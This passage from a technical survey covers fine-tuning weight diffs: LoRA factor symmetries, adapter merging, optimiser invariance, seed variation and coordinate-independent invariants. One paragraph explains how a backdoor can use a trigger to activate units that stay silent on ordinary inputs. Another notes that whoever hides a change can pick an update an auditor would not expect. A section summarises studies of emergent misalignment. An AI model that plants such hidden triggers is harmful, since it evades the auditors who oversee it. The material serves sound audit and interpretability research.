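| Top 12 indices that stayed in the top 12 | 5 | 4 |
| Lowest quarter that stayed in the lowest quarter | 55 of 96 | 45 of 72 |
| Accuracy gap after deleting one lowest quarter or the other | 0.34 points | 0.00 points |
| Highest quarter that stayed in the highest quarter | 44 of 96 | 48 of 72 |
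| Accuracy gap after deleting one highest quarter or the other | 1.03 points | 0.25 points |

The rankings were unreliable, but pruning by them did little harm, probably because these adapters have more ranks than they need. Kim chose the rescalings, and ordinary training may not produce such large ones. But the test only rescaled the indices, which is the mildest part of the freedom in choosing G. Giving each index's column and row equal lengths before measuring made the rankings agree completely, but this wouldn't work if G had mixed the indices, because the components would then be different.

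### What the factors do determine

Since G connects all the full-rank pairs with the same product, any quantity that G can't change depends only on BA. The most useful ones are:

- the product BA itself, and so its norm and its cosine with another update;
- the column space of B, which contains every output the adapter can produce;
- the row space of A, which contains every input direction the adapter responds to;
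- the projection matrices onto those spaces, P_B = B(B^T B)^{-1}B^T and P_A = A^T(AA^T)^{-1}A;
- the SVD of BA.

*LoRA-Muon* (Cesista, Simal and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-line proof that the projections are unchanged. Replacing B with BG turns P_B into BG(G^T B^T BG)^{-1}G^T B^T, and the G's cancel. If BA has rank below r, one should use the column and row spaces of BA instead, since those of B and A may include directions that have no effect on BA.

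The SVD of BA is cheap to compute, because there is no need to form the large matrix:

1. Apply the QR decomposition to both factors, which gives B = Q_B R_B and A^T = Q_A R_A. The columns of Q_B and Q_A are perpendicular and have length one, while R_B and R_A are r-by-r.
2. Multiply the small matrices to get the core, C = R_B R_A^T.
3. Compute the SVD of the core, C = USV^T.
4. The SVD of the update is then BA = (Q_B U) S (Q_A V)^T.

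For a matrix with m rows and n columns, the number of operations grows with (m + n)r². For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix at rank 16, that is about 2 million, compared with 69 billion (4,096³) for an SVD of the full matrix. Both figures leave out constant factors, which are too small to offset the difference.

In the example with t = 4, B is already triangular, so Q_B is the identity. The columns of Q_A are (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the core has rows (1.8, 2.4) and (−0.8, 0.6). These rows are perpendicular and have lengths 3 and 1, which are the singular values of diag(3, 1). Step 4 then recovers the original input and output directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), which do not depend on t.

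Two choices remain open. First, flipping the signs of an output direction and its input direction together leaves their term the same, so only their joint sign is arbitrary. Second, if two singular values are equal, one can rotate their output directions within the plane they span, as long as one rotates the input directions by the same amount. If the values are nearly equal, a small change to the matrix can rotate the directions a lot. For example, adding 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries of diag(3, 2.99) turns its singular directions by about 32 degrees. In such a case, it is worth reporting the plane rather than the individual directions.

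### Comparing and merging adapters

Comparing two training runs by their A matrices alone, as people sometimes do, can be misleading. (B, A) and (−B, −A) give the same update, but the cosine between A and −A is −1. Two adapters can also have identical A matrices and opposite updates, as (B, A) and (−B, A) do. The cosine between the updates avoids both problems, and it can also be computed without forming large matrices. The dot product of B_1A_1 and B_2A_2 is the trace of (B_1^T B_2)(A_2A_1^T), where both factors are r-by-r. To compare only the input directions, one can take the trace of the product of the two P_A matrices and divide by r, which gives 1 if the row spaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.

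Merging is riskier because it produces a new model. The equal-weight average of two updates is ½B_1A_1 + ½B_2A_2. Averaging the factors first gives

½(B_1 + B_2) · ½(A_1 + A_2) = ¼(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1).

*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) works this out for general weights and merges the products instead of the factors. In the factor average, each adapter's own update has half its intended weight, and the cross terms connect one adapter's input directions to the other's output directions. Averaging (B, A) with the equivalent pair (−B, −A) gives zero, so merging these two identical updates would have no effect. Factor averaging is exact if the two adapters share one of their factors, for example when both were trained with the same frozen A.

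Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, use this to test merging rules. A rule is well defined only if it gives the same result for every equivalent choice of factors. Task arithmetic meets this condition because it adds and subtracts whole updates, but LoraHub does not, because it forms weighted sums of the A's and of the B's and then multiplies the two sums.

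The error can be large with trained adapters. *TwistedMerge* (2026) took five groups of eight rank-4 adapters for an image classifier, replaced their factors with equivalent ones and merged them again. Factor averaging produced a relative change in the merged update about 3.2 higher than a method that first aligned the factors. Merging through an SVD of the full updates was also stable. These adapters acted on a single layer of features, so the figure may differ for a transformer.

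Merging methods vary. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which merges adapters to suit an individual user's preferences, averages the factors by default. *Open Vision Banana* (2026) places the weighted B's side by side and stacks the A's vertically. The product is then exactly the weighted sum of the updates, but merging n adapters of rank 64 produces one of rank 64n. Another method averages the updates and keeps the r largest terms of the SVD, which brings the result back to rank r. *Latent Merger* (2026) uses both this method and factor averaging as baselines.

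*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) uses another method, Geometric Alignment Merging. It computes the SVD of each update, rotates the singular directions to match a reference adapter as closely as possible, and averages the pieces. Because it starts from the SVD, the result doesn't depend on which factors are stored in the files. The result generally differs from the average of the updates, because the averaged pieces also combine directions from different adapters, but the two are equal when all the adapters have the same row and column spaces.

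### How training chooses the factors

In an ordinary training run, the starting point and the optimiser decide which of the equivalent pairs ends up in the file. Standard LoRA starts with a random A and B = 0, so the adapted model is at first identical to the base model. Write Z for the gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix. The gradient for B is then ZA^T, and the gradient for A is B^T Z, which is zero at the start. The first step therefore leaves A alone. With plain gradient descent and learning rate η, it sets B to −ηZA^T, which gives the update

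ΔW = −ηZA^T A.

This update responds only to inputs in the row space of the random A, so early in training the random draw of A affects ΔW as well as the factors.

Gradient descent also constrains the factors. With very small steps and equal learning rates, B^T B − AA^T stays constant during training, as the corresponding quantity for queries and keys did in Morrow's attention experiment. This matrix is symmetric, so at rank 16 it has 136 independent entries and fixes 136 of the 256 free numbers. The other 120 depend on the training path. Li and colleagues derive a general form of this law in their atlas, and note that larger steps make the quantity drift and that the law doesn't cover momentum or Adam.

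Adam also depends on the basis used to write the factors. According to the atlas, starting from (BG, G^{-1}A) instead of (B, A) generally changes Adam's sequence of updates ΔW unless G only reorders the indices and flips signs, whereas gradient descent gives the same sequence for any rotation G. Individual indices could therefore develop some distinct properties under Adam, as coordinates of the residual stream do.

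Some methods start from a nonzero product, so the product BA of the trained factors is not the weight diff. PiSSA sets the initial product B_0A_0 to the top singular components of the pretrained matrix and subtracts it from the frozen weights, so that the model still starts unchanged. The weight diff is BA − B_0A_0, which can have rank 2r.

#### A compression test

Koike-Akino (2026), in *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes*, used compression to look for arbitrary variation in an adapter's factors. If the factors contain such variation, an equivalent pair might compress to a smaller file. The search tried different choices of G and kept those that reduced the compressed file size.

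| Adapter | Compressed size | Bytes saved | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public rank-8 adapter for Qwen3 | 4,287,504 | 857 | 0.02% |
| Five checkpoints from one public training run | 60,567,188 | 97 | 0.00016% |
| Artificial rank-4 history with scrambled factors | 6,162 | 3,418 | 55.5% |

The scrambled history was a control. It shows that the method can detect disorder, but only by searching over all invertible matrices G. Rotations, reorderings and sign flips saved no bytes. For the Qwen3 adapter, rebalancing scales was enough to save 838 of the 857 bytes.

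If the factors had jumped to unrelated coordinates between the five checkpoints, undoing the jumps should have made the differences between checkpoints much easier to compress. The search almost never found such an improvement, which suggests that factors keep their coordinates within a run. But it changed one checkpoint at a time, so it could have missed improvements that need coordinated changes to several. The result for the single Qwen3 adapter is weaker evidence, because trained weights are almost as hard to compress as noise in any coordinates. Neither result supports comparing factors between separate runs, which start from different random A matrices unless they share a seed.

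### Choosing a basis or ignoring it

Some methods remove this freedom. The simplest way is to freeze A, as LoRA-FA does. If A has full row rank, each possible update then has exactly one B. LoRA-XS freezes both outer matrices, which it takes from the SVD of the pretrained weights, and trains only an r-by-r matrix between them. Two adapters with the same frozen matrices share coordinates, so one can compare their trained matrices entry by entry. However, freezing matrices also reduces the set of possible updates.

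*Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (Doyle, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces BayesLoRA, which keeps both factors trainable but gives each index its own noise level. The training objective rewards noise that does little harm to task performance, so unhelpful indices become noisy enough to delete. Mixing a quiet index with a noisy one would produce correlated noise, which the method doesn't allow. The researchers prove that if every index has a different variance, the only remaining symmetries are reorderings and sign flips. In BayesLoRA itself, the noise grows with the weights, so one can still rescale each index, but this doesn't change the noise-to-signal ratio used to decide which indices to delete.

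To test the resulting order, the researchers added the components of two adapters one at a time, from the least noisy to the noisiest, and measured how quickly the sum captured the squared norm of BA. This order captured it much faster than a random order and came close to the SVD, which is the best possible. The learned indices therefore contain information about BA. But the researchers didn't compare this order with sorting the components of an ordinary LoRA adapter by size, so the test doesn't show how much the noise contributed. Someone who only wants to analyze a finished adapter can compute the SVD directly.

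Other researchers have built optimisers that ignore the choice of factors. Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, illustrate the problem with the loss ½(xy − 1)², where the numbers x and y play the parts of the two factors. The pairs (2, 2) and (1, 4) both have the product 4. This is the product after one step with a learning rate of 0.01:

| Starting pair | Gradient descent | ScaledGD | RefLoRA |
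| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 2) | 3.764 | 3.940 | 3.764 |
| (1, 4) | 3.494 | 3.940 | 3.764 |

ScaledGD multiplies B's gradient by (AA^T)^{-1} and A's gradient by (B^T B)^{-1}, which cancels the effect of G. RefLoRA in effect switches to a balanced pair, here (2, 2), before each step.

LoRA-Muon gets the same independence from the projection matrices. If msign(M) is the matrix M with all its non-zero singular values set to 1, its ideal step is

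−(η/2)[msign(ZP_A) + msign(P_B Z)].

Z, P_A and P_B are the same for every equivalent pair, so the step must be too. Cesista and colleagues show that the core of an earlier optimiser, LoRA-RITE, computes the same update using QR decompositions. They also show that the update of another optimiser, Spectron, changes even when the factors are only rescaled. In their experiments on small models trained on Shakespeare, rescaling the factors hardly changed which learning rates worked for LoRA-Muon but did change the results for Spectron.

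Practical details can undo this independence. At the standard start B = 0, B^T B has no inverse, and a common remedy is to add a small constant to its diagonal. Li and colleagues show in the atlas that with this constant, ScaledGD is invariant only to rotations of the factors, and that combining it with Adam reduces the invariance to reorderings and sign flips. Even exact independence concerns only the path of ΔW during training. The finished file still contains one of many equivalent factor pairs, and its indices have no more meaning than those of an adapter trained with Adam.

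The SVD of BA still depends on the host network's coordinates, because BA changes with them like any other weight diff. Anyone making a claim about an adapter's strongest direction therefore has to name the checkpoint the adapter belongs to.

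## Different updates with the same effect

The symmetries in the previous sections leave a network's output unchanged on every possible input. Two updates can also match in a looser sense, either by having the same effect on every input that occurs in practice or by having effects that match within some tolerance, such as one point of accuracy. For example, suppose the matrix [2, 5] only receives inputs whose second coordinate is 0. Changing it to [2, 12] makes no difference on those inputs, and changing it to [2.01, 5] changes the output by half a percent. Neither case involves a parameter symmetry. Which updates match in this looser sense depends on the inputs, how training works and how much redundancy the model has.

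### Equivalent starting points, different results

Two equivalent models can stop being equivalent after the same fine-tuning if one is a rescaled version of the other. Reordering hidden units doesn't cause this problem. If someone reorders a base model's units and then fine-tunes it with Adam on the same batches, the result is the ordinary fine-tune with its units reordered (apart from rounding), because Adam applies the same rule to every weight.

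Kim gives an example with two weights in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*. The model is f = ab and the loss is f²/2, so training pushes the output towards zero. The starting points (1, 1) and (c, 1/c) both give an output of 1. Adam's first step moves each weight by the learning rate η, however large its gradient is (ignoring a small stabilising constant). The outputs become

(1 − η)(1 − η) = 1 − 2η + η² and (c − η)(1/c − η) = 1 − η(c + 1/c) + η²,

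which differ by η(c + 1/c − 2). With η = 0.01 and c = 10, the outputs are 0.980 and 0.899. With c = 1,000, the second output jumps to −9.0, and its loss rises from 0.5 to about 40. The diff is (−0.01, −0.01) in every case. To stay equivalent to the first run, the second would have to move its first weight by cη and its second by η/c.

Kim proves that standard optimisers all have this problem. Suppose an optimiser updates each matrix using only that matrix's own gradients, plus weight decay. Making a matrix c times larger and its partner c times smaller makes the first matrix's gradients c times smaller. To keep the rescaled model equivalent to the original at the same learning rate, the optimiser would have to take steps c times larger for that first matrix. Gradient descent takes smaller steps, and Adam takes steps of the same size. The theorem covers gradient descent with or without momentum,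 RMSProp, Adam, AdamW and Lion. It doesn't cover optimisers that use one matrix of a pair to set the step for the other, as ScaledGD does for LoRA factors.

Kim measured the effect in GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Dividing every query matrix by 8 and multiplying every key matrix by 8 changed none of the model's top predictions on 16,384 held-out tokens. Kim then fine-tuned the original and the edited model on the same Wikipedia text for 200 AdamW steps. The reference run started from balanced weights, in which each query matrix had the same norm as its key matrix, and each value matrix had the same norm as its output matrix.

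| Starting weights | Top predictions that differ from the reference | Held-out loss above the reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edited | 7.3% | 0.0134 |
| Edited, then partly rebalanced every ten steps | 1.1% | 0.00002 |
| As released | 0.65% | 0.0006 |
| Edited, then fully balanced before training | 0% | 0 |

Balancing works in the last row because it sends every rescaled copy of a model to the same weights, so the runs are identical from the first step. If training resumes with saved optimiser state, Adam's running averages must be converted to match. The reference's loss fell from 3.389 to 2.975, so the edited model learned nearly as much overall, but its top prediction differed from the reference's for about one token in fourteen.

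The edit changed the ratio between the query and key norms by a factor of 64, far more than ordinary pretraining, which changed it by a factor of at most about 6 in Pythia 410M and hardly at all in Pythia 1B. The 0.65% for the released weights is a better guide to what happens without such an edit, though it comes from a single run. Larger imbalances can also make training worse. In a 124-million-parameter model, over seven seeds, a rescaling that grew with depth raised the final perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 20.84 to 24.62, and rebalancing brought it back to 20.85.

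The base model's function, the data and the optimiser settings don't determine the diff, even up to symmetry, because models tuned with all three the same can still compute different functions. This isn't a source of variation among fine-tunes of one released checkpoint, since they all start from the same weights.

### Input directions that never occur

A matrix W affects a model only through the products Wx, where x is an input that reaches it. If Nx = 0 for all those inputs, then

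(W + ΔW + N)x = (W + ΔW)x,

and no experiment on those inputs can tell the update ΔW from ΔW + N.

Suppose W has m rows and n columns, and the inputs span k dimensions. Each row of N must be perpendicular to all the inputs, which leaves n − k free numbers per row and m(n − k) in total. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and a test set of 500 tokens, k is at most 500, so at least 14.7 million of the update's 16.8 million dimensions are free. Inputs from a large body of text may well span all n dimensions, and then only N = 0 has exactly no effect. But if the inputs have only tiny components in some directions, an N whose rows lie in those directions will have a small effect unless N is very large.

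The architecture prevents some input directions from ever occurring. Once the gains and shifts of a LayerNorm are folded into the next matrix, the coordinates that reach that matrix always sum to zero, so adding the same number to every entry in one of its rows never changes the output. Other directions are unused only on ordinary data. For example, if a ReLU unit stays off on every ordinary prompt, its outgoing weights can take any values without affecting the output on those prompts.

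On a new input x, the outputs of the two updates differ by Nx. This difference depends only on the part of x outside the span of the usual inputs, and it can be arbitrarily large because N can be. A backdoor can exploit this by using a trigger to activate a unit that is off on ordinary prompts, so that the unit's outgoing weights begin to affect the output.

Plain gradient descent never adds such an N to the update, at least for the training inputs. The gradient for W is a sum of terms gx^T, where x is a training input and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. Every row of the update is therefore a combination of training inputs, so the update changes the matrix's output only for inputs that overlap with at least one training input. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports a related pattern in language models, where update directions tend to be more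 similar when the activations on training and evaluation prompts overlap more.

Adam can add an N. If all the training inputs are multiples of (3, 1), gradient descent changes each row of W only along (3, 1). Adam's first step changes each row along (1, 1) or (−1, −1), both of which have a component in the unused direction (1, −3). LoRA can also add an N, because the rows of BA are combinations of the rows of A, which start out random.

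### Repeating a fine-tune with a new seed

LoRA runs that differ only in their random seed can produce very different updates with nearly the same effect. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained rank-32 adapters for the attention matrices of Qwen3-4B on solutions to mathematics problems. The updates from two runs of the same method with different seeds had a cosine of only 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest. Their strongest output directions agreed at 0.99, but their strongest input directions agreed at only 0.07. Averaging the two updates raised the loss by only 0.004, so the runs had probably found much the same solution.

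The formula for the first LoRA step, ΔW = −ηZA^T A, suggests why. The full-matrix gradient Z is a sum of terms g_i x_i^T, so the effect of the step on an input x is

ΔWx = −η Σ_i g_i (Ax_i)·(Ax).

The random A affects the result only through the dot products (Ax_i)·(Ax), which equal x_i·x on average when A is suitably scaled. Every seed therefore gives the effect of an ordinary gradient step plus noise that shrinks as the rank grows. The output directions come from the g_i, which are the same for every seed, but the input directions lie in the row space of A, which changes with the seed.

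Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, measured the effect of the seed throughout a whole model. They fine-tuned Qwen3-Omni, which processes text, audio and video, to predict the brain activity of people watching television. They trained 15 adapters with different seeds and compared all 105 pairs. The last value in the table is a correlation, and the others are cosines.

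| Compared between seeds | Average agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Weight updates | 0.026 |
| Change in one module's output | 0.151 |
| Change in the features after 1 layer | 0.355 |
| Change in the features after 16 layers | 0.595 |
| Change in the features at the layer used for prediction | 0.860 |
| Change in the predicted brain activity | 0.934 |

The updates were nearly perpendicular and not small, with largest singular values 0.6 to 0.8 times those of the frozen matrices. Yet they produced almost the same predictions. The seed-specific part of a prediction was about a tenth of its total size and had a correlation of −0.003 with the measured brain activity, so it was effectively noise. Ying and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare adapters by their activations rather than their weights.

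Adapters that learn different things also have low cosines, so a low cosine doesn't show whether two adapters learned the same thing. *Mostly Reading* (2026) compared 150 adapters, each for a different document, and found a mean cosine of 0.0066. This is far above chance, since random updates of the same shape have cosines of about 0.00002. However, adapters for closely related documents were almost as close to perpendicular as adapters for unrelated ones.

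A high cosine can mislead as well. With the same seed, Nikolich and colleagues found a cosine of 0.996 between the updates from training on all the solutions and training only on the correct ones. By this measure, different methods with the same seed were far more alike than runs of one method with different seeds. Five of their six methods also had almost the same strongest input directions. But those runs started from the same random A, and the agreement disappeared when the seed changed, so it does not show that the methods respond to the same features of the text.

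### Components that can replace one another

A model can also learn more than it needs, so that several parts of the diff are each enough to produce most of the improvement. Liao, Bao and Cao (2026) studied this in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* using CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They fine-tuned the last six blocks of its image encoder to classify images, using fixed text descriptions of the classes as targets. One task used synthetic financial charts with 13 kinds of pattern. The others used flowers, satellite images and aircraft, and they repeated the flower task on a smaller version of CLIP.

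They edited each tuned model in two ways:

- *Reversion* restores selected weights to their base values and keeps the rest of the diff. The resulting drop in accuracy measures how necessary the selected changes are.
- *Retention* keeps only the selected changes and restores everything else. Recovery is the share of the fine-tune's improvement that remains, (kept − base)/(tuned − base), where each term is an accuracy.

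The table compares the changes to the value and output matrices (VO) with the changes to the MLP.

| Task | Base accuracy | Tuned accuracy | Points lost by reverting VO | Recovery from VO alone | Points lost by reverting MLP | Recovery from MLP alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charts | 13.6% | 98.5% | 0.0 | 0.808 | 1.4 | 0.989 |
| Flowers | 78.7% | 99.0% | 1.5 | 0.547 | 5.0 | 0.862 |
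| Satellite images | 47.0% | 97.7% | 1.0 | 0.869 | 2.4 | 0.960 |
| Aircraft | 31.1% | 74.3% | 6.1 | 0.428 | 12.7 | 0.682 |
| Flowers, smaller model | 69.7% | 97.4% | 3.0 | 0.438 | 12.4 | 0.808 |

On charts, keeping only the VO changes raises accuracy from 13.6% to 82.2%. Reverting them doesn't lower accuracy, so someone who ran only that test would wrongly conclude that they didn't matter. The fractions of the improvement recovered by the VO changes alone and by the other changes alone add up to 1.8, so they can't be shares of a single total. The researchers had predicted that VO alone would recover at most 0.25 of the improvement, but it recovered more in all five settings.

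This is partly because accuracy has a ceiling. Suppose the base model scores the correct class 1 point below its closest rival, the VO changes add 2 points and the MLP changes add 3. Either set of changes is enough to classify the image correctly, so reverting only one doesn't reduce accuracy, even though each contributes separately to the score.

On charts, reverting VO lowers the average margin between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class from 7.6 to 6.1, but accuracy stays at 98.5%. Measured by margin, VO alone recovers 0.28 of the improvement, the query and key matrices 0.15, and the MLP 0.69. These fractions sum to 1.12, and the sums for the other four settings are between 0.84 and 0.96. Additive contributions would sum to 1. Much of the redundancy therefore seems to come from the tuned model having a larger margin than correct classification requires,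 rather than from components duplicating each other's effects.

Random parts of the diff also recover a lot of the improvement. In each layer, Liao and colleagues kept a random sixth of the weight changes, the same number as VO contains. This recovered 0.555 of the loss improvement on charts and 0.280 on aircraft, compared with 0.745 and 0.504 for VO. VO did better than all ten random selections in every setting, so the choice of changes matters. But the comparison matched only the number of changes, not their size, so VO's advantage could partly reflect larger changes.

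#### Describing the changes in words

Liao and colleagues also tried to read the diff as text. For each attention head, they took the change in W_OV, which doesn't depend on the head's internal basis, and computed its two strongest output directions. CLIP's final projection maps these directions into the space it uses for text. For each direction, they then picked ten phrases, from a large dictionary, that together best reconstructed it. They called a head coherent if the ten included a phrase about the task and the best task phrase matched the direction more closely than it would match 99.9% of random directions.

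In the chart model, 41 of the 96 heads were coherent. The researchers repeated the training with the same images and settings but with generic phrases as the targets. The loss still fell, from 0.527 to 0.037, but no head was coherent. The financial content of the diff therefore came from the text targets, and a model can learn from the same images without acquiring that content.

A readable change may not matter for accuracy. Reverting all the VO changes in the chart model didn't reduce its accuracy, but removing only 56 readable directions from the same model lowered it by 2.9 points. This is probably because the edit removed everything the heads wrote along those directions, including what they had written before fine-tuning. On average, that was 28 times as large as the change itself.

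Researchers had already found that locating a component doesn't show that it is needed. As Liao and colleagues recount, Peter Hase and others showed in 2023 that causal tracing, a method for locating facts inside a language model, doesn't necessarily predict where editing will succeed. Other work found backup heads, which take over when researchers disable the heads that normally do a task.

#### Strong and weak directions

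Parts of the update to a single matrix can be interchangeable too. In *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two rank-64 adapters with DPO, one mostly on short calculations and the other on multi-step problems. They used SVD to split each update into its 16 strongest directions and the rest. The weaker directions alone left the model close to the base model. When they combined the strong directions from one adapter with the weak ones from the other, the result behaved like the adapter that supplied the strong directions.

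The weak directions still had some effect, however. For the adapter trained on multi-step problems, the strong directions alone did better on unfamiliar tasks than the full update. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the 16 strongest directions after every training step, the model learned less, especially for unfamiliar tasks. Whether two updates count as the same within a tolerance therefore depends on what one measures.

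### Different data, similar misbehaviour

Fine-tuning a model on bad advice about one subject can make it behave badly on unrelated ones, which researchers call emergent misalignment. They can use this effect to test whether updates from different data have something in common. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, examined three adapters for Qwen2.5-14B, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. The adapters shifted the model's activations in nearly the same direction, with an agreement of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters.

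Nadaf also used the model from before the misaligned fine-tuning to identify a few directions in the residual stream that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. But removing the identified directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so the intervention wasn't specific to the broader misbehaviour.

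In a separate experiment, Nadaf trained only the matrices that write to the stream and removed the same directions from their gradients, so that the matrices couldn't learn to write along them. Misaligned answers reached 26.6%, compared with 26.7% in an unrestricted run, so a different update produced nearly the same rate of misbehaviour. One possible explanation is that the base model's weights already write along these directions, and changing a later layer's inputs can make that layer write more along them. The two experiments trained different sets of matrices, so their results aren't directly comparable, but each had its own control.

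A smaller study found common locations as well as common directions. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained adapters for Qwen2.5-3B on the same three subjects and ranked 368 attention heads by how far each one pushed the model towards misaligned answers. Three heads were in the top five for all three adapters. They then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the base model.

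| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

They also swapped the outputs of the three common heads between models. On average, another model's outputs restored 0.59 to 1.19 times the effect of the model's own outputs. These results come from only nine prompts, and the heads aren't the whole mechanism, since some misaligned answers remained in every model. Still, the results suggest the three fine-tunes reached similar behaviour partly through the same components.

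### How much of the freedom training uses

Ordinary training may produce only a small part of the enormous set of updates with a given effect. Fine-tunes of a released model all start from the same weights, and gradient descent doesn't change the weights along unused input directions. Much of the variation between LoRA runs comes from the randomly initialised matrix A, which full fine-tuning doesn't have. If training strongly favours some of the equivalent updates, the diffs researchers encounter could be much more alike than they have to be.

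Altaf's repeated full fine-tunes offer some support for this. The cosines between runs ranged from 0.08 to 0.42, far above chance. The overlap between two runs' 16 strongest output directions, which is 1 when the two sets span the same space, was also far above chance.

| Pair of updates | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same kind of data, new seed and sample | 0.26–0.32 | 0.34–0.51 |
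| Different kinds of data | 0.20–0.22 | 0.12–0.13 |
| Update and random directions | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Some of the remaining difference came from using different samples. A longer Qwen run on code reused 97% of an earlier run's examples, and its cosine with that run was 0.448, compared with 0.083 for the run on a new sample.

But even 0.448 is far from 1. In the repeated pairs for which Altaf reports both runs' average training losses, the losses differ by at most 0.01, so updates that fit their data about equally well can still point in quite different directions. Altaf didn't compare the models' answers, so it isn't clear how much of the difference between the updates affects behaviour. Evidence from Nikolich and colleagues suggests that LoRA training strongly constrains the output directions but hardly constrains the input directions.

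Someone with the training data can measure how much a diff varies by repeating the fine-tune with several seeds. A direction that appears every time is much more likely to reflect the data than one that appears only once. An auditor who has only the two checkpoints can't repeat the fine-tune. The auditor also can't assume that the diff is typical of ordinary training, because someone hiding a change can choose an update that training would be very unlikely to produce.

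## Quantities that do not depend on the coordinates

Earlier sections gave invariants for a single head, hidden unit or adapter. A diff involves two networks, so a quantity may stay the same when the same symmetry is applied to both but change when it is applied to only one. The table is ordered from quantities close to the weights to quantities close to behaviour, and assumes that the normalisation gains have been folded into the weight matrices that follow them.

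| Quantity | Formula | New basis in a head, or new order and scale of hidden units, in the tuned model alone | Same rotation of both residual streams | Rotation of the tuned model's stream alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head differences | ΔW_QK and ΔW_OV | same | rotate with the stream | change |
| Differences of matched unit functions | a′σ(w′·x) − aσ(w·x) | same | rotate with the stream | change |
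| Token-to-token products | Δ(W_U W_OV W_E) | same | same | same |
| Input-weighted change | tr(ΔW Σ ΔW^T) | can change | same | changes |
| Change in output | average divergence between predictions | same | same | same |

### Changes in a whole head

For an attention head, one can multiply the paired matrices first and subtract afterwards. If W_O and W_V are the base matrices, the change in their product is

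ΔW_OV = (W_O + ΔW_O)(W_V + ΔW_V) − W_O W_V = ΔW_O W_V + W_O ΔW_V + ΔW_O ΔW_V.

Suppose W_V and W_O are both the 2-by-2 identity matrix in the base model, and fine-tuning changes W_V to diag(1.5, 1). We can rewrite the tuned head using the matrix N whose rows are (1, 1) and (0, 1), which replaces W_V with N W_V and W_O with W_O N^{-1}.

| Tuned head | ΔW_V (rows) | ΔW_O (rows) | ΔW_OV (rows) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
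| As trained | (0.5, 0), (0, 0) | (0, 0), (0, 0) | (0.5, 0), (0, 0) |
| Rewritten with N | (0.5, 1), (0, 0) | (0, −1), (0, 0) | (0.5, 0), (0, 0) |

Both raw diffs change, but the 1 in ΔW_V and the −1 in ΔW_O cancel in the sum. The separate terms of the expansion are not invariant, though they would be if both heads had been rewritten with N, since ΔW_O N^{-1} N W_V = ΔW_O W_V. So the claim "this head now copies more of the first coordinate" is true however the tuned head is written, but the claim "the change went through the value matrix" also requires the two heads to share a basis.

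*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead uses a raw measure, the square root of the sum of the squared Frobenius norms of ΔW_Q, ΔW_K, ΔW_V and ΔW_O in each layer. In the example, this gives 0.5 for the head as trained and 1.5 for the rewritten one, while the norm of ΔW_OV is 0.5 for both. The raw measure is less misleading for an ordinary fine-tune, which keeps the base model's coordinates. But comparisons between layers still depend on how each layer divides scale between its paired matrices. If fine-tuning changed only W_V, doubling W_V and halving W_O in both the base and fine-tuned models would double that layer's score.

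The matrix ΔW_OV has d² entries but rank at most 2d_head, because it is the difference of two products of rank d_head. One can therefore store it as two thin matrices and compute its SVD with the same QR method as for an adapter.

The query–key change likewise expands into ΔW_Q^T W_K + W_Q^T ΔW_K + ΔW_Q^T ΔW_K. Part of it may have no effect, because adding the same constant to all of a query's scores does not change the softmax output. Tran and colleagues therefore subtract the mean of each row of W_QK before comparing heads. This does not change the attention weights if all inputs to the head have the same coordinate sum, as they do with LayerNorm once its gain and shift are folded into the next layer. With RMSNorm, the subtraction can remove a difference that affects attention.

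Under RoPE, ΔW_QK describes only the change in the score at offset zero, where a token attends to itself. Even there, only its symmetric part affects the score, since h^T W_QK h is the same for W_QK and its transpose. Describing the change at every offset requires the change in W_Q^T R_n W_K for every n, or equivalently the changes in W_Q^T P_i W_K and W_Q^T J_i W_K for every plane i. For example, if W_Q and W_K in a one-plane head change from the identity to diag(2, 1) and diag(0.5, 1), then ΔW_QK is zero. But W_Q^T J W_K changes from rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) to rows (0, −2) and (0.5, 0), so the head attends differently at most distances.

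A large change in W_QK may barely affect the attention weights. If there are only two positions, with scores of 10 and 0, raising the 10 to 12 shifts less than 0.005% of the attention.

### Changes in hidden units

In an MLP block, one can subtract the functions that matched units add to the output:

a′_j σ(w′_j·x + b′_j) − a_j σ(w_j·x + b_j).

After an ordinary fine-tune, each unit's match is the unit with the same index. If someone has reordered the units, they have to be matched first. The sum of the differences between matched units' contributions to the output on x, plus any change in the output bias, is the exact change in the block's output on x.

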